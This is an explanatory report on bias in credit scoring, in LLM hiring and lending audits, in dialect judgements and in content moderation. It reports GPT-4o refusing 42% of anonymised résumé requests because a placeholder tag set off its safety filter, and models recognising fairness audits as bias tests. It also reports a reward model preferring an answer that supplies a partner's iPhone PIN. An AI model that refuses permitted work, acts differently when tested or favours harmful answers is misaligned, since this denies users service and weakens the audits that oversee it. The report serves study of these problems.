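Lenders have traditionally predicted default with logistic regression, which weights each fact about a borrower, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. A random forest instead builds hundreds of decision trees, each of which repeatedly splits borrowers into smaller groups, for example by income and then by loan size. It can learn that low income greatly affects the risk of default on a large loan but barely affects it on a small one, without anyone having to specify that interaction in advance.

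Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2018), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared the two on more than nine million US mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. The random forest was only slightly more accurate, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.857, but it changed many individual predictions. In a column for VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, the team reports that predicted risk fell for about 65% of white and Asian borrowers and about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. (The paper itself puts the difference at roughly 10 percentage points.)

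A crude model rates all borrowers near the average risk. A better model spreads its estimates out, so some borrowers are rated safer than before and others must lose because they are rated riskier. Which borrowers lose depends on how incomes and scores are distributed in each group. If the better model penalises very low values more steeply, a group with more people at those values does worse.

The random forest was better than logistic regression at inferring race from the other facts, but most of its gain in accuracy came from fitting the permitted facts more closely. When Fuster and colleagues added each borrower's race to the logistic regression, that produced at most 8% of the total improvement. A ban on using race would therefore not have prevented the unequal result.

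The study simulated a competitive mortgage market to estimate the effects on borrowers. With the random forest, the share of borrowers accepted rose by about 0.9 percentage points, and the increase was largest for Black borrowers. Average interest rates rose by 0.04 percentage points for Black borrowers and fell by 0.02 for Asian borrowers. On the average Black borrower's loan of about $173,000, the increase adds roughly $70 a year at first. The spread of rates also increased about twice as much within the Black and Hispanic groups as among white borrowers. The data contained only mortgages that lenders had made, so the study provides little evidence about the people they had been turning away.

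### Better models and poor files

Those people appear in the data behind *Credit Scores*, which covers a million households with credit files, whether or not they had a mortgage. Its machine-learning model, which used only information the law allows, reached an average AUC of about 0.91, compared with about 0.85 for the conventional score. The conventional score put 41% of people in the wrong risk band. It misplaced 70% of "near prime" borrowers, who are just below the safer bands, and 26% of the safest borrowers.

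The improvement was largest for people with thin files, few types of loan or a past default. Young people, low-income people and, in most cases, minorities rose in the ranking. The new model gave more weight to how much people owed and less to a short credit history and recent credit applications, which count against people who are just starting out.

The study presents this as contradicting Blattner and Nelson, but the two results are easier to reconcile than that. Blattner and Nelson's models were only about as accurate as the commercial score. Their test therefore shows that separate models for each group do not close the gap, but it does not show whether a much better model would. The *Credit Scores* data included borrowers' postcodes but not their race, so the findings on minorities are less direct. A model can also make better use of a limited credit file and still predict more accurately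 from a more informative one.

### An audit that points the other way

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) had access to all the information that a lender's software used, which researchers rarely get. It examined 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US online platform made in 2019 with no human involvement, and compared the lender's profits by group. The reasoning goes back to the economist Gary Becker. If a lender prices every loan correctly for its risk, loans to each group should be about equally profitable, and a group whose loans earn more is paying too much.

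The lender earned 7.7% a year on loans to Black borrowers and between 8.3% and 8.8% on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 8.3% on loans to men and 9.1% on loans to women. Relative to risk, loans to Black borrowers and to men therefore appear to have been cheap, and loans to women expensive.

The researchers checked several other explanations. The lender aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, so loans to Black borrowers and men, who were among the riskier groups, should have been more profitable. The pattern also persisted when the team estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first offer, which rules out better comparison shopping as the explanation. A model that the team rebuilt from the lender's data underestimated Black borrowers' risk of default and slightly overestimated women's. Adding race and sex to the model, which US law forbids lenders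 to do, corrected both errors, but it would also have cut approvals for Black borrowers by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points.

The audit covers one lender and tests prices, so it would miss a lender that wrongly refused creditworthy Black applicants but priced the loans it made fairly. It also relies on race labels estimated from names. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites small-business loan data in which a method based on names and addresses found an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, while a method based on images found a gap of 2.3 points. Errors in estimating race tend to hide differences between groups, so the true difference in profits could be larger than Coots and colleagues estimate.

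### Score gaps across the population

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, linked the credit files of more than 25 million people to census and tax records, so they did not have to guess anyone's race. In 2020 the average score was 745 for Asian, 719 for white, 670 for Hispanic, 641 for Native American and 621 for Black people. The gap by class was similar. Among people aged 35 to 42, those with parents in the poorest fifth averaged 630 and those with parents in the richest fifth averaged 740. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income had about the same scores as white people whose parents were at the 25th.

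Whether these scores are biased depends on how bias is measured. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind within four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. By that measure, the score is too generous to Black people. But among people who did not fall behind at all in those four years, Black people's earlier scores were 71 points lower than white people's, and people from the poorest fifth of families scored 76 points lower than those from the richest fifth.

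Both results can be true at once. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that when two groups repay at different rates, no score can pass both tests unless it predicts perfectly. Blattner and Nelson also ran simulations in which the groups' true risks differed and the scores were noisy but had no built-in bias, and the groups still defaulted at different rates at the same score.

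Bakker and colleagues emphasize repayment more than thin files. By age 25, 69% of Black people had a payment at least 90 days late on their record, compared with 31% of white people, mostly on credit cards, student loans and other bills. More than a decade of income data explained only about 30% of the racial gap. The researchers suggest that some files are thin because an early missed payment cut off later borrowing. If so, more precise scores would help those who can repay but leave much of the gap in place.

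### Who counts as harmed

The evidence above gives different answers depending on what the researchers measured.

| Measure | Finding | Who looks worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Blattner and Nelson: lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others | Minorities |
| Price after a change of model | Fuster and colleagues: rates rose by 0.04 points for Black borrowers | Black borrowers, slightly |
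| Lender's profit | Coots and colleagues: higher on loans to women, lower on loans to Black borrowers | Women, and borrowers who are not Black |
| Default at the same score | Bakker and colleagues: 61% for Black people and 47% for white people | White people |
| Earlier score of people who repaid | Bakker and colleagues: 71 points lower for Black people | Black people |

Default rates among people who got loans are the easiest figures to misread. Suppose a lender judges default risk perfectly and refuses everyone whose risk is above 10%. If approved applicants average a 2% risk in one group and an 8% risk in another, the second group will default four times as often, although the lender applied the same rule to both. Coots and colleagues used profits to avoid this problem.

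Profit is a good test of whether a lender charges people fairly for the risk they pose, but a weaker guide to who bears the harm. A reliable Black applicant with a short credit file is harmed by noise in her score whether or not the average Black borrower gets a bargain. The last row of the table comes closest to counting people like her. It shows who bears the lender's mistakes, but not that anyone could have avoided them, because a gap would appear even if the lender used all the available information correctly. A cheap loan can also harm a borrower who cannot repay it, because the default goes on their file.

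### What thin data predicts for general-purpose models

If the same mechanism operates in general-purpose AI, people will get worse service when a model has little data on them or on people like them. Credit research supports one half of that prediction more strongly than the other.

The minority applicants Blattner and Nelson studied were disadvantaged mainly because little information was available about each of them, and giving their group more weight in training hardly helped. But minorities made up 23% of that training sample, which left tens of thousands of examples to learn from. Speakers of a language with little digital text are far less well represented, so credit scoring probably understates how much scarce training data harms them.

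A chatbot usually has no information about its user beyond what the user types. By the logic of the formula, it should fall back on the typical case, so its answers about tax or sick pay will suit someone with one employer and one country of residence. A user can correct this by explaining her circumstances, if she knows which ones matter. An applicant cannot do this when a lender uses a language model to judge her credit file, so the old problem of thin data returns unchanged.

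Credit scoring errors also differ from errors in a chatbot's advice because some of them help the person being scored, as when a noisy score gets an unreliable applicant a loan. A wrong dose or a missed deadline almost never benefits the person who asked. Thin data should therefore harm people more consistently through a chatbot's advice than through a lender's decisions, at least among those who keep using the chatbot.

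Some people with thin data are not among those lenders have treated worst. A well-paid engineer who moves to the United States arrives with a blank credit file, because American lenders generally cannot see her foreign credit history. She would have appeared in few studies of lending discrimination, but a forecast that used thin data to identify people at risk would include her.

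## Hiring and lending decisions made by language models

An employer can give a general-purpose model a job title and a résumé and ask whether to interview the applicant, and a lender can ask it whether to approve a mortgage application. The model then does work that a recruiter, a loan officer or a scoring formula did before, so the earlier pattern of harm should be most likely to carry over in these uses. Researchers can test this with a method that economists use to detect discrimination by people.

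### The paired audit

Researchers test for discrimination with paired audits, in which two applications differ in only one trait. In the best-known example, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers in Boston and Chicago fictitious résumés with names that sounded either white or Black. Employers called back about 9.7% of the white-sounding applicants and 6.5% of the Black-sounding ones. In a larger study published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points, or by 1.6 points within the same employer and occupation.

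This method works well on language models. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would notice, but a model can process each request with no memory of the last one. Researchers can therefore change only the name and repeat the test thousands of times.

A paired audit detects unequal treatment of equal applicants, which is only one kind of harm. The lender in the credit example refused Ben because his short credit file gave a noisy score. It would pass a paired audit on race, since it would have refused him under any name.

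### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the paired audit to 14 models released since May 2023. They built four pairs of fictitious candidates for each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs at large US companies, or 24,024 pairs in total. Both candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. They told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

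Most pairs get the same answer twice and so reveal nothing about names. The evidence comes from the one-sided decisions, where one candidate gets a yes and the other a no. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap between the two acceptance rates is therefore

$$\frac{953 - 443}{24{,}024} = 0.0212,$$

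or 2.12 percentage points. If names made no difference, the 1,396 one-sided decisions should split about evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from an even split:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|953 - 443| - 1)^2}{953 + 443} \approx 186$$

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 about one time in twenty, so it is unlikely to explain this result. The gap almost equals the 2.1 percentage points that Kline, Rose and Walters found among human employers.

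None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of those results are no longer significant under a stricter test that corrects for the number of models tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Share of candidates accepted | Only the white-named candidate accepted | Only the Black-named candidate accepted | Gap in points (+ favours white names) | Pairs with a one-sided decision |
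|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | 5.9% |

GPT-oss-120b treated the two groups almost equally on average, but the last column shows that it often changed its answer when the name changed. The figures in its row imply that a candidate it accepted would have had about a 45% chance of refusal under the other name. Gao and colleagues did not compare two white names, so we can't tell how much of this is due to race and how much to any small change in the text. Either way, a qualified person can lose an interview for no reason, and a burden ratio would not capture these losses because they fall on both groups alike.

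The results for sex show the same pattern. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women and two showed no gap. Most of these differences are small, but Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, accepted about 28% of women and 22% of men, a gap of 5.8 points, with an overall acceptance rate of 25%. The men's rate was 79% of the women's, and US regulators treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a warning sign of discrimination.

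Gao and colleagues suggest that the change comes from post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from raw text, often by having people rate its answers. They think post-training first overcorrected for the prejudice in the text and has since moved towards neutrality. This is plausible, but the study includes only one model from 2023, so it cannot separate the effect of the year from the quirks of GPT-3.5. In 2023, other researchers were already finding models that favoured women and minorities.

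### What a one-word answer leaves out

The test is much simpler than real recruitment. The prompts included the company, job title, location and date, but no job description. The models answered in one word, and the researchers switched off reasoning, the working-out a model can do before answering, for the GPT-5 models. All the jobs were entry-level, nobody reviewed the answers, and candidates did not compete directly with each other.

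Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the form of the question affects the results. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, applications for jobs, loans and emergency medical care that differed in the applicant's name. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant gap after correction for multiple tests. Applications with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names on the five-point scale, a difference that might be real but is tiny. Being listed first improved an application's rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race measured in the rankings.

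Vohra and Ravikiran also checked whether the models could recognise the test. When four identical applications appeared under four names, the models always ranked them equal, and when asked afterwards what the request was for, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The researchers then hid the comparison among applications of different quality, and the models mentioned bias testing in only 2% of their answers. The names still made no detectable difference, which makes it less likely that the good results come only from models giving fairer answers when they recognise a test. The evidence is firmer for hiring than for lending and medical triage, where the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a small penalty. The study also used only 12 basic applications in each field.

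Richer context can bring gaps back, in either direction. In a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details, and interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Kitahara and Yamaguchi, who work at the Japanese staffing company Recruit, found gaps in the opposite direction when they varied the job advertisement in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). In the six small, freely downloadable models they tested, words such as "competitive" and "dominant" in an advertisement lowered the scores of female candidates, and phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" lowered those of candidates who were not white.

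The smaller study's prompts stated each candidate's race or sex outright, and a follow-up test found that this label was the main cause of the effect, so the result may not apply to ordinary résumés. But it does show a gap in the larger audit, which could not have detected the effect of an advertisement's wording because its prompts contained no advertisements.

Human recruiters may not catch biased recommendations. Kitahara and Yamaguchi cite a 2025 experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from a simulated AI that favoured some races. Even when the bias was moderate, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

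### Black men, women's pay and Japanese résumés

Averages by race and by sex can hide a penalty for people in a particular combination of groups. Jiafu An and colleagues' 2025 study of about 361,000 résumés found that leading models scored women higher but Black men lower. The race comparison by Gao and colleagues pools men and women, so both findings could be right. If a model scored Black women three points above white women and Black men one point below white men, a sample with equal numbers of men and women would show a one-point advantage for Black candidates.

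In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan reported a stronger penalty for Black men in tests of embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can find the résumés most similar to a job description. The models favored White-associated names in 85% of comparisons. An employer's search tool may use such a model to choose which résumés a chatbot or recruiter reads, so the process can be unfair even if the chatbot is fair.

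The results for pay differ again. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, for men and women from six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. GPT-4o-mini put men's salaries $899 higher on average, although it had favoured women by 1.85 points in the yes-or-no test by Gao and colleagues. Gaps between racial groups varied more from model to model.

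The male and female résumés differed in how they described the candidate, as well as in names and pronouns. The men's versions contained phrases such as "technical lead", and the women's contained phrases such as "people manager". Keita and colleagues separated the two influences on a sample of 300 résumés. Where they detected an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap, and the descriptions accounted for the rest. This matters in practice because letters of recommendation also tend to describe women and men differently.

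In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested older models, from the time of Llama 2 and GPT-4. The models chose women about 14% more often than otherwise identical men, but most of them, though not GPT-4, recommended paying women less. Across all industries, the pay gap was under three cents on the dollar. The hiring preference helps women whom the model would otherwise have turned down, while women it would have hired anyway lose pay in every year they stay in the job.

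*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) found that language models also favoured women in a Japanese hiring test. Five models scored 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, with Japanese instructions and names, for jobs including finance manager, doctor, secretary and nurse. Women scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, though one model showed no significant preference. Women hold only about 11% of management positions in Japan, so if the models simply copied local prejudice, their preference for women should have weakened or reversed there. The result suggests that the preference comes from something the models share and not from the local labour market. However, the résumés were converted from an existing dataset of Western-style ones, so the test changed the language and format more than the careers.

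Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried two remedies. Telling the models to ignore the candidate's sex made no meaningful difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all the effect, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests because the tag that replaced the name triggered its safety filter.

### Real applications without names

Removing names does not make groups pass at equal rates. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed names, addresses and other personal details from about 10,000 real applications and had general-purpose models score them. They counted an applicant as passing if the score was at or above the model's median. For each model, they divided the pass rate of the lowest-scoring racial group by that of the highest. These ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81, and most were below the four-fifths line.

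The applicants had different qualifications, so the test does not show that the models treated equal candidates unequally. The ratios also depend heavily on which groups have the highest and lowest pass rates. GPT-4o passed 77% of Asian applicants, 69% of white applicants, 66% of Black applicants and 59% of Native American applicants. Its ratio of 0.77 compares the pass rates of Native American and Asian applicants. The ratio of the Black pass rate to the white pass rate is 0.96.

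Anzenberg and colleagues work for Eightfold, which sells a specialised screening product. They report that this product was more accurate and more even-handed, with a lowest racial ratio of 0.96. Their commercial interest is a reason for caution, as is their measure of accuracy, which counts a candidate as good if an employer had interviewed or hired them. Still, the study points to a problem that a paired audit of names cannot reveal. A résumé without a name still lists schools, employers and activities, and any of them can serve as a proxy, or stand-in, for a person's race, sex or class.

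### Neighbourhoods in mortgage applications

In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of neighbourhood, a proxy with a long history in lending. They took 8,373 real US mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents and showed each one to a language model twice, first as recorded and then with the neighbourhood's relative income and minority share changed. The changed values came from a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's own income, loan and debts stayed the same.

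Three of the four models denied the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The gap was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. In New York, it denied 55% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34% of the same applications when they appeared to come from white neighbourhoods, a gap of 20.6 percentage points. Averaged over all the states and groups in the study, its gap was 12.0 points, compared with 8.8 for a version of the same model adapted for finance and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. Mistral-7B had almost no gap, at 0.6 points.

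The models also had to choose reasons for each denial from a standard list. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Mistral cited "other" in 51% of denials, compared with 8% for the same applications in white neighbourhoods. The finance model cited credit history more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no information about credit history. These differences make a denial more harmful, because an applicant told that her debts are too high can pay some off and apply again, but one told "other" cannot fix the problem or dispute it. US rules require lenders to give specific reasons.

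Agarwal and colleagues added instructions against discrimination, with mixed results. Telling Llama-3.1-8B that neighbourhood demographics must not influence its decision cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner increased the gap to 14.1. Under some instructions, the models gave "other" as the reason for minority neighbourhoods in more states and groups than they did without the instructions.

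There are several reasons not to treat these numbers as a forecast of actual lending. The models were small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and lenders are more likely to choose larger ones. Human lenders had denied every application in the sample, so approving the white version was not necessarily the right decision. The prompt also stated the minority share as a percentage, which is a more explicit cue than an address.

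The prompts also left out credit scores, savings and employment history. When an application contains little information, a model may rely on the neighbourhood, much as a lender with a noisy credit score relies on the average for all applicants. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the missing data could have inflated the gaps. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such penalty in lending, but they used newer models, fuller credit files and only names as the cue. A useful next test would be to give one model the same mortgage file with and without a credit score and see whether including the score shrinks the neighbourhood gap.

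### Dialect

People also reveal their background through their writing. African American English, a variety spoken by many Black Americans, has its own grammar, in which a speaker may leave out "is" where standard American English requires it. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed language models pairs of messages with the same meaning, one in each variety, and measured how likely the models were to describe the writer with various adjectives. Their method adapts the matched-guise test, in which linguists ask listeners to judge the same words in different accents or languages.

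Most of the models linked African American English with adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes researchers had recorded since the 1930s. The same models were much more complimentary when the prompt named Black people openly. The models also suggested less prestigious jobs for writers of African American English. Larger models were no better, and training on human feedback widened the gap between what the models said about Black people and how they judged the dialect.

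Two 2026 studies show that the problem persists, though the effects vary a good deal in size. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the African American English version worse on nearly every trait. The differences were mostly small to moderate when the models rated each tweet separately, but they grew when the two versions appeared together, by about 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank several cover letters creates a similar comparison. Retraining one model to give both versions the same score narrowed the gap for about half of the traits in separate ratings, but worked less reliably in side-by-side ratings.

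Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested how ten models judged tenants, neighbours and roommates who used standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Pidgin or Nigerian Standard English, the formal variety used in schools and offices. On average, the models were roughly 17% more likely to attach a negative adjective to a speaker of African American English than to someone saying the same thing in standard American English. They were about 13% more likely to do so for Nigerian Pidgin and about 15% less likely for Nigerian Standard English. Speakers of the two Nigerian varieties share a nationality and usually a race, so the models respond partly to education and prestige, not only to race. A well-educated Nigerian applicant might avoid a penalty that a less-educated one would face.

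These effects are small, only modestly larger than the differences Abdullah and Orji found in a control where the speaker merely liked red instead of blue. The models also raised the probability of opposites, linking Nigerian Pidgin with both "loud" and "quiet" roommates, which looks more like confusion than a coherent prejudice. The varieties the models predicted least well also had the most negative associations, which would fit the thin-data explanation, though four varieties are too few to establish it. The study also measures word probabilities, not decisions about tenants.

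### Why proxies might survive training

The usual explanation for these results is that a language model picks up associations from its training text, and post-training corrects them only where the people rating its answers notice a problem. Raters readily mark down an answer that insults a racial group, but they are much less likely to notice that an answer is slightly colder because the question was in a certain dialect, or that a loan denial depends on the neighbourhood. Post-training may therefore change what a model does when race is obvious and leave its associations with less obvious cues in place.

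Post-training can also add bias. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then use it to score new answers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on the same questions and answers in standard English and in African American English. The reward models matched human choices four percentage points less often on average in African American English, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model scored a refusal highest when the exchange was in standard English, but preferred an answer that supplied a PIN when it was in African American English.

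Mire and colleagues produced those dialect texts with automatic rules, and all 17 reward models scored the standard English answers higher than these translations. When people had written both versions, however, 11 of the 17 models gave African American English the higher average score, though some of the differences were tiny. Some of the apparent prejudice may therefore be a reaction to awkward translations.

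A better test of the explanation is to follow one model across different cues, and Llama-3.1-8B appears in three of the studies.

| Study | What revealed the group | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The applicant's name | Accepted Black-named candidates 3.0 points more often |
| Agarwal and colleagues | The neighbourhood's minority share | Denied loans in minority neighbourhoods 12.0 points more often |
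| Kondapally and colleagues | The dialect of a tweet | Rated African American English worse on most traits |

At first sight, this is what the explanation predicts. The model favoured Black names more than any other model in its audit, and it also treated minority neighbourhoods the most harshly in the mortgage study. An employer that checked only for bias by name would have concluded that the model, if anything, favoured Black applicants.

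But a percentage of minority residents is a visible cue. So is a man's name, and the models still estimated higher salaries for men. The most direct evidence against the explanation that post-training suppresses bias whenever race is visible comes from a variation in which Kondapally and colleagues told the models which dialect each tweet was in. If the explanation were right, naming the dialect should have reduced the bias. It did for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3 when they rated tweets one at a time, but it increased the bias for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini when they compared tweets side by side.

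A narrower version of the explanation fits better. Post-training seems to change a model's behaviour on questions similar to those it covered, such as whether to interview a candidate with a Black-sounding name. Researchers have asked that question since 2004, and developers had good reason to anticipate it. Post-training seems to have much less effect when the same group appears through an unfamiliar cue or in an unfamiliar task, whether or not the cue is visible. This is an inference from studies that used different models and prompts. To test it properly, researchers would need to try the same names, neighbourhoods and dialects on one model before and after post-training.

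If the narrower version is right, the people most at risk from a language model that screens applicants are those who stand out in ways auditors seldom test. Some belong to groups that earlier systems harmed, such as residents of minority neighbourhoods. Others, such as speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, rarely appear in the earlier evidence.

### The Workday lawsuit

The most important legal test so far concerns recruitment software, not a general-purpose chatbot. Workday sells software that helps employers compare applicants with job requirements. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

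In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). She also rejected the logic of Workday's argument that California's civil rights laws do not apply. She thought the argument would perversely expose the California company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*.

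On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and reject proposed nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability claims, which it says would include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that customers choose which features to switch on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the age group.

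That last argument points to a practical obstacle for applicants who suspect that software rejected them. They usually see only the rejection. They cannot tell whether a model scored their application, and they cannot send the same employer a second copy under another name. A group of thousands can demand the company's records and compare outcomes, which few individuals could afford. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, so one feature of it could affect the same person at many employers.

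No court has yet decided whether Workday's hiring software discriminated against anyone. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a hearing on whether to break up the group of applicants claiming age discrimination is due on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, the 15,000 applicants would have to pursue their age claims individually.

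## Content moderation and model safeguards in different languages

Large platforms use software to make most decisions about which posts to hide and which abuse reports to act on. Unlike a rejected job applicant, someone whose post a platform quietly hides may never find out, and someone who reports abuse and gets no response seldom learns why. Chatbots make a related decision whenever they answer or refuse a request, and developers call the training and filtering that make them refuse harmful requests "safeguards". Both kinds of software have to recognise harm in whatever language a person uses, but developers have far more examples of harm in English than in any other language.

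### Two errors, and why one community can suffer both

Moderation software can remove harmless posts or miss harmful ones. Most systems score each post for how harmful it looks, and the platform removes everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more abuse but also removes more harmless posts. If the software is equally accurate in every language, a community should therefore suffer mainly from one of these errors, depending on where the platform sets the threshold.

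In an invented example, the scores of harmless and harmful posts both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. In language A, the average harmful post scores 3 points higher than the average harmless one. In language B, for which the developer had less data, it scores only 1 point higher, so the two curves overlap much more.

| Invented example | Harmless posts removed | Harmful posts missed |
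|---|---|---|
| Language A, threshold halfway between the averages | 7% | 7% |
| Language B, threshold halfway between the averages | 31% | 31% |
| Language B, threshold lowered to miss as little as in A | 69% | 7% |
| Language B, threshold raised to remove as little as in A | 7% | 69% |

At the halfway threshold, speakers of B face higher rates of both kinds of error. Moving the threshold reduces one kind but increases the other, so the developer has to improve the scores to reduce both.

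Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that both errors, wrongful removal and missed abuse, come from judging a message by its words rather than by what it does. An adult stranger asking a child to keep their chats secret from her mother might use the same words as an older brother planning a surprise present, and none of those words would appear on a list of offensive terms. All three have ties to a company that develops software for detecting harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in this view. They acknowledge that the evidence for the two errors comes mostly from different communities. Researchers have documented wrongful removal best for dialects of English, and missed abuse best for languages with little training data.

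### African American English

In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues examined datasets researchers used to train hate speech detectors. The people who labelled the tweets in these datasets had more often attached labels such as "offensive" to tweets with features of African American English. Models trained on the labels repeated the pattern. They were up to twice as likely to call a tweet offensive if it was in African American English, or if its author identified as African American. When Sap and colleagues told labellers a tweet's probable dialect, the labellers became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Some of the bias therefore came from labellers misreading the dialect.

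A follow-up study in 2022 found that labellers who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A detector trained on their labels would remove more of what Black users write and less of the abuse aimed at them.

African American English is a variety of English, the language for which developers have the most data, so a lack of data cannot explain this case. The hiring research found that language models also rate writers of the dialect lower. Detection systems have similar trouble with slurs that a group has reclaimed. In 2021 Paul Röttger and colleagues tested four systems on harmless sentences containing such slurs, and the systems classified only about 18% to 40% of them correctly. The same systems classified harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training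 data contained plenty of it.

### Spending by country

Companies have invested unevenly in moderation, as Facebook's budget shows. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, disclosed thousands of internal documents known as the Facebook Papers. According to The New York Times, one document showed that the company set aside 87% of its global budget for time spent classifying misinformation for the United States and 13% for the rest of the world. North Americans made up about 10% of daily users, which works out at roughly 60 times as much per user as elsewhere. The company replied that the figures were incomplete and left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked in other countries.

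According to another document, reported by Politico, the company's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time.

In other places, the larger problem was abusive posts that stayed up. A human rights assessment commissioned by Facebook concluded that the company had not done enough before 2018 to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that Facebook's parent company, Meta, had failed to respond properly to posts attacking Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, and that its algorithms had spread them further. Neither report shows how many lives better moderation would have saved, but the potential harm was far greater than that of deleting a post.

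The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US non-profit organisation, later studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua through interviews and surveys. People reported that platforms left harmful posts up and removed or hid harmless ones, and some users had begun to disguise sensitive words to avoid this. Companies also treated Arabic as one language, so moderators from North Africa had to judge posts in dialects from other regions. Quechua is hard to moderate because little is written in it online, and Maghrebi Arabic because it is a spoken form that differs greatly from the written standard. The studies did not measure how often the platforms were wrong. Users usually cannot see why a post reached few readers, so some of the suppression they suspected may have had other causes.

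### Five open moderation systems in eleven languages

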